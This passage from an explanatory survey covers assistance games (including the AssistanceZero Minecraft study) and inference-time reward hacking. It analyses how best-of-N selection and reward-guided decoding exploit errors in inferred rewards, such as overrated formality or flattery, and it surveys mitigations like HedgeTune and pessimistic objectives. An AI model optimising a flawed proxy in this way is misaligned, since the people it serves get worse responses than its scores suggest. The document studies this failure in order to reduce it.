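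The person can also choose actions to teach the robot. Suppose the person's own quickest path runs beside the lava without touching it, so the robot would normally learn nothing from seeing them take it. They could agree with the robot to make an obvious detour, which lowers their reward by 1 unit, whenever lava is harmful. The robot takes the clean route if it sees the detour and crosses the lava if it doesn't. Their combined reward averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6. But the robot has to know the convention. It can also misread the person. If they wander off to look at some flowers, a robot that expects to be taught will take this as a warning and miss a harmless short cut.

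In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that such teaching emerges when a computer solves for the best strategies. The person's actions teach, the robot interprets them as teaching, and the person gets more of what they want. These games are hard to solve because the original method had to consider every combination of actions the person might take under the possible rewards. With five actions and ten rewards, that is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations at each step. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. Their version also no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational.

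No general method yet provably learns to play assistance games optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. It proposes a learning method for a narrower class called communication games.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, but can't see the person's plan. Each correct change to the blocks earns 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1.

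Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a model of how people build, then trained an assistant to work with it. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates inference from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move from both players' actions so far. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves, scoring each by its average reward over the predicted houses. If it looked only one move ahead, it would place a block whenever it predicted a more than 50% chance that the block was right.

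The model of the person made a large difference. Models that simply maximised reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted real players badly and built too quickly. The Boltzmann-like model finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Assistants trained with these models did worst when paired with other models. The researchers instead used a model that combined imitation of five real players with some planning, and it finished 26% in three minutes. With this model, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179.

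In a later experiment, sixteen people each built one house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated the helpers from 1 to 5 without being told which was which.

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating | 90% confidence interval |
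|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

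This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from a few actions and be useful before it is certain. The comparison with imitation is weaker evidence, because the imitation-trained assistant was pre-trained on simulated building and then learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human comparisons, since people would find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The participants had a plan on the screen showing exactly what to build, so they never had to work out what they wanted.

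Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, by treating each message as a move and giving a simulated user a task that the assistant can't see. The assistant would earn its reward at the end of the conversation, so asking a clarifying question could increase that reward. But designers would have to write the set of possible tasks in advance. The experiment tested AssistanceZero on houses from the same collection it had learned from, so the results don't show how well it would perform on other kinds of building.

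## When optimisation exploits errors in the inferred reward

An agent that searches for a high reward finds good options, but it also finds options that its reward function overrates. The simplest case is best-of-N selection, where the assistant returns the highest-scoring of N responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares selecting an overrated response to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

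### Picking the best of 100

Suppose the true quality of an assistant's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inferred reward is the true quality plus an independent normal error with variance v. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected score of the winner = 2.51 × √(1 + v)

expected true quality of the winner = 2.51 / √(1 + v)

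| Error variance v | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 9 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

With less data, v is usually larger. Raising v from 1 to 9 more than doubles the winning score but cuts the winner's quality by more than half. Judged by the score, then, the assistant seems to do best when its inferred reward is least accurate.

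An agent that knew v could divide every score by 1 + v. The same response would still score highest, but the agent would expect its quality to be about 0.8 and could return a trusted response worth 1 instead. Averaging over a posterior applies this discount automatically if the prior and the choice model are right. Using only the best-fitting weights leaves the discount out, and with only a few comparisons those weights can grow without limit.

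The errors of a few-shot reward are also less independent than in this example, because they all come from the same few weights. If the agent gives formality too much weight, it overrates every formal response, and the highest-scoring response is likely to be one of the most formal. A policy trained on the reward can exploit this error further by learning to write more formally than any of the original 100 responses.

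### Errors that make a longer search harmful

With normally distributed errors, a longer search still helps, though slowly. When v is 9, increasing the number of responses from 100 to 1,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 0.79 to 1.03.

Rare but very large errors change this. Suppose v is 1 for 99% of responses, while the other 1% have huge positive errors that are unrelated to quality and vary so much that the largest one determines the winner. If the sample includes any of these responses, the winner's expected quality is 0. Overall expected quality is then 0.98 for best-of-10, rises to 1.08 for best-of-20, and falls to 0.65 for best-of-100 and practically 0 for best-of-1,000.

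In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a general version for true rewards within a fixed range and errors independent of them. With normal errors, more responses keep improving the result. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common still, the highest-scoring response eventually becomes no better than a random one. This is because under a normal distribution, an error of 50 is far less likely than an error of 49, so a score of 50 is strong evidence of at least some quality. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the two errors are about equally likely, so the same score is almost no evidence of quality.

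Errors can also be correlated with quality. If v is 9 and the correlation is −0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an expected quality of −0.47, which is worse than a random response. With a correlation of +0.5, its expected quality is 1.74. A negative correlation is realistic, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured features such as flattery that people slightly disliked.

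Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they are largest for bad responses. Suppose half the responses have a quality of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the rest have a quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. Among 100 responses, the top score is about 3.2 for the good ones and 6.7 for the bad ones, so the assistant nearly always returns a bad one. In one simulation of this kind by Gui and colleagues, the reward ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet a longer search made the result worse.

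They also examined real reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Failures among the top-scoring responses were rare, and all occurred in code generation. This is only mildly reassuring for a reward inferred from a dozen choices. Those reward models were trained on far more data, and pools of 32 can't show what happens in a much longer search.

### Choosing how strongly to select

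Khalaf and colleagues looked for the point at which further selection stops helping. They replace each score with its percentile u among the model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward of best-of-N is

f(N) = ∫ r(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

The factor N·uᴺ⁻¹ concentrates near 1 as N grows, so a larger N depends more on the highest-scoring responses.

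For example, suppose a response's true reward equals its percentile under the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of responses have a true reward of 0. A random response then has an average true reward of 0.45. Choosing the best of 4 responses by inferred reward raises the average to 0.62, the highest for any number of responses, but choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 0.006.

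Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that f has at most one turning point if the true reward is bounded and more selection steadily shifts probability from lower scores to higher ones, as it does in best-of-N. But these conditions aren't enough. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-N, f rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues proved that f can't have more turning points than r. So if the average true reward rises with the score and then falls near the top, f has at most one peak.

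When there is a single peak, an algorithm called HedgeTune can find it. Developers supply a set of responses with their proxy scores and true rewards, and HedgeTune solves for the N at which the slope of f is zero. It can also tune *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the N responses at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. At the best λ, true reward and score percentile are uncorrelated among the selected responses.

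In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong for only the top 5%. With about 50 or more responses, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model labelled these comparisons and supplied the true reward, so no person judged the results. Where longer searches reduced the true reward, tuning kept it at its peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

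Soft selection seems to help less with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates at a time. The overall benefit was modest, and no single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error.

### Ranking accuracy and the quality of the text

Developers usually judge a personal reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of a user's held-out choices that it predicts correctly. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking accuracy predicts how well the reward guides a language model.

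They used *reward-guided decoding*, which applies the reward while the model is writing and so avoids training a separate policy for each user. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

log(probability of the token) + λ × (reward for the text with that token added)

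The researchers also defined *policy accuracy*, which they measure by adding up this combined score over each of two existing responses and checking whether the one the user preferred gets the higher total.

They used three datasets. The first contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 choices from each of 31 new users. The second, PRISM, has about 15 choices from each of 139 new users. They built the third, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and the titles the researchers gave them, with about 49 choices from each of 126 new users. Pref-LaMP includes what each user wrote, so the generated text can be compared with it directly.

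Ranking accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings of the methods agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. One method for the summaries ranked 77% of pairs correctly by itself but only 50–55% when combined with a language model, compared with 62–65% for the language model without any reward. LoRe, the factorised reward that Cai and colleagues also tested, did much better, at 83% and 81%. On PRISM, every personal reward was less accurate than one shared by everybody.

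The link to the text itself was even weaker. The table shows results on Pref-LaMP for a 7-billion-parameter language model. The last column shows how many words the generated titles share with the authors' own titles.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| One shared reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe with a different training schedule | 85.0% | 41.1 |
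| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

In-context learning, which shows the model a user's past examples, beat every reward-guided method with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters when the examples were relevant to the new abstract. With smaller models, the best reward-guided methods did better. The measure may favour in-context learning, because an author's new title is likely to reuse words from their old ones. The advantage might be smaller for a preference about tone.

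Rezk and colleagues also used each reward model to score its own results, a common way to evaluate guided decoding. At 3 billion parameters, the output of a method called GenARM scored higher than the unguided output every time under GenARM's own reward model, although its word overlap with the authors' titles was lower (43.3 compared with 44.9).

Part of the problem may be that most reward models learn from complete responses, while decoding needs scores for unfinished ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because GenARM is designed to score individual tokens. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gives more evidence that steering is harder than selecting. Its personalised ranking model chose better responses as the number of candidates grew, on all nine datasets. Using it to steer a single response was usually less effective than using it to pick the best of four. A personal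 reward may therefore be useful for choosing between finished responses even if it guides generation poorly.

Better tests of ranking help only a little. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduced a benchmark that predicted the order of reward models in later use better than two existing benchmarks did, but its rank correlation was only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with results from training a policy.

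### Protecting against every correlated reward

Instead of trusting the proxy, Liu and colleagues plan for the worst true reward that has a correlation of r with it under a reference policy, which for an assistant could be the original language model. After rescaling the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under that policy, they maximise

guaranteed gain = r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

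Here g is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. The result is a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations. It holds if r is correct and the new policy does only things the reference policy might also do.

The best-of-N example shows how conservative this is. When v is 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, and χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1.

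| Responses | Expected gain if errors are normal | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −2.86 |

The true reward could be terrible for the top-scoring responses and still have a correlation of 0.71 with the proxy, because those responses are rare in ordinary behaviour. To get the best guarantee, an agent would choose from only three responses. If the errors were normal, this would give up about two-thirds of the gain available from choosing among 100. When v is 9, the correlation falls to 0.32 and only best-of-2 has a positive guarantee, of 0.06.

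Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including simulations of traffic control and a pandemic. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy. Their method generally did better under the worst-case reward, the quantity it optimises. Under the true reward, it beat ORPO in two environments and did worse in three, though ORPO's developers had used the true reward to tune ORPO.

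The results also depended heavily on r. In the traffic simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −1,004. The new method achieved −750 with r = 0.3 and −733 with r = 0.4, but did worse than the reference with r = 0.2 (−1,313) and r = 0.5 (−1,034). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown.

### Learning a reward before seeing the options

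Separating learning from optimisation can cause failure. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study an agent that has to learn everything from data. Every response is either good or bad, and a reference model produces a good one with probability at least γ. The agent trains on prompts with k labelled responses each, then has to pick a good one from k responses to a new prompt.

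In one of their examples, the possible responses have a fixed order, say by length. For each prompt, every response up to some limit is good and every longer one is bad. The limits follow no pattern, so those for earlier prompts don't help predict the limit for a new one. The reference model writes only two responses to each prompt, one at the limit and one a step beyond it. An agent that learns a good-or-bad reward function in advance will on average mislabel at least half of the responses to new prompts.

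The agent can solve this problem by sampling at test time, without learning where the length limit is. If it draws enough responses to the new prompt, at least one is almost certainly good. The shortest must then be good too, because under every reward in this class, any response shorter than a good one is also good.

However, a numerical reward that decreased with length would also solve this example. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether numerical rewards would work more generally, so their result doesn't show that a Bradley-Terry reward must fail.

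Choosing the shortest response is a form of pessimism, since the agent accepts only what every remaining candidate reward accepts. Pessimism can leave the agent with no acceptable response. For example, one of two responses might be good for every prompt except a single unknown one, where only the other is good. The agent can't rule out that a new prompt is the exception, so neither response is acceptable under every candidate, even though always choosing the usual response would be wrong for only one prompt.

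The paper therefore proposes a tournament. The agent learns to pick the good response from a pair of one good and one bad. It then compares every pair of responses to the new prompt and returns the response with the most wins. If it judges every good-bad pair correctly, each good response beats all the bad ones, so a bad response can't have the most wins.

They proved that learning is possible exactly when the *alignment dimension* is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which every pattern of winners fits some reward in the class. It is zero in the length example because the shorter response is never worse.

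Learning can require many examples even when the dimension is finite. If one response in five is good and the agent is allowed to fail on 5% of prompts, the proof uses 19 responses per prompt. The number of training prompts it requires is then more than 250,000 times the dimension, multiplied by an unspecified constant, although better methods might need fewer.

### What a dozen answers can support

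HedgeTune needs true rewards for the highest-scoring responses, and a small random sample may include none of these. In the example where the top 5% of responses are worthless, a random sample of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends HedgeTune to work with a small calibration set, but every item in that set still needs a true reward.

The correlation r is just as hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating it from a labelled sample. If the labels for 12 responses had a correlation of 0.7 with the proxy, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.21 to 0.91, which covers most of the values tried in the traffic simulation. Pairwise choices alone don't provide the numerical ratings this calculation needs.

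Developers could instead calibrate N on earlier users. They could infer a reward from 12 of an earlier user's answers, let the assistant select from N responses for different values of N, and compare its picks with that user's other judgements. This requires some users who have judged many responses to the same prompt. The resulting N would be best for a typical user, but may be too large for someone whose unusual tastes make the inferred reward less accurate.

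An agent with a posterior over rewards can be pessimistic without a calibration set. It can score each response under several plausible rewards and avoid responses that score badly under some of them, much as in worst-case planning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a related approach kept improving as N grew, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined. But if the prior leaves out the relevant feature, the plausible rewards will all be wrong in the same way.

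With so few answers, it may be best to save a question for the end. When v is 9, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an expected quality of 0.79. If the assistant shows the user the two highest-scoring responses and the user picks the better one without error, this rises to 1.27. If the user makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts with β = 1, it is still about 1.07. Both are higher than the 1.03 from scoring 1,000 responses and taking the top one. The user's judgement helps because it doesn't share the errors that put those two responses on top. But if both are long because the inferred reward gives length too much weight, the user can't correct that by choosing between them, so the assistant should offer a shorter response as well.
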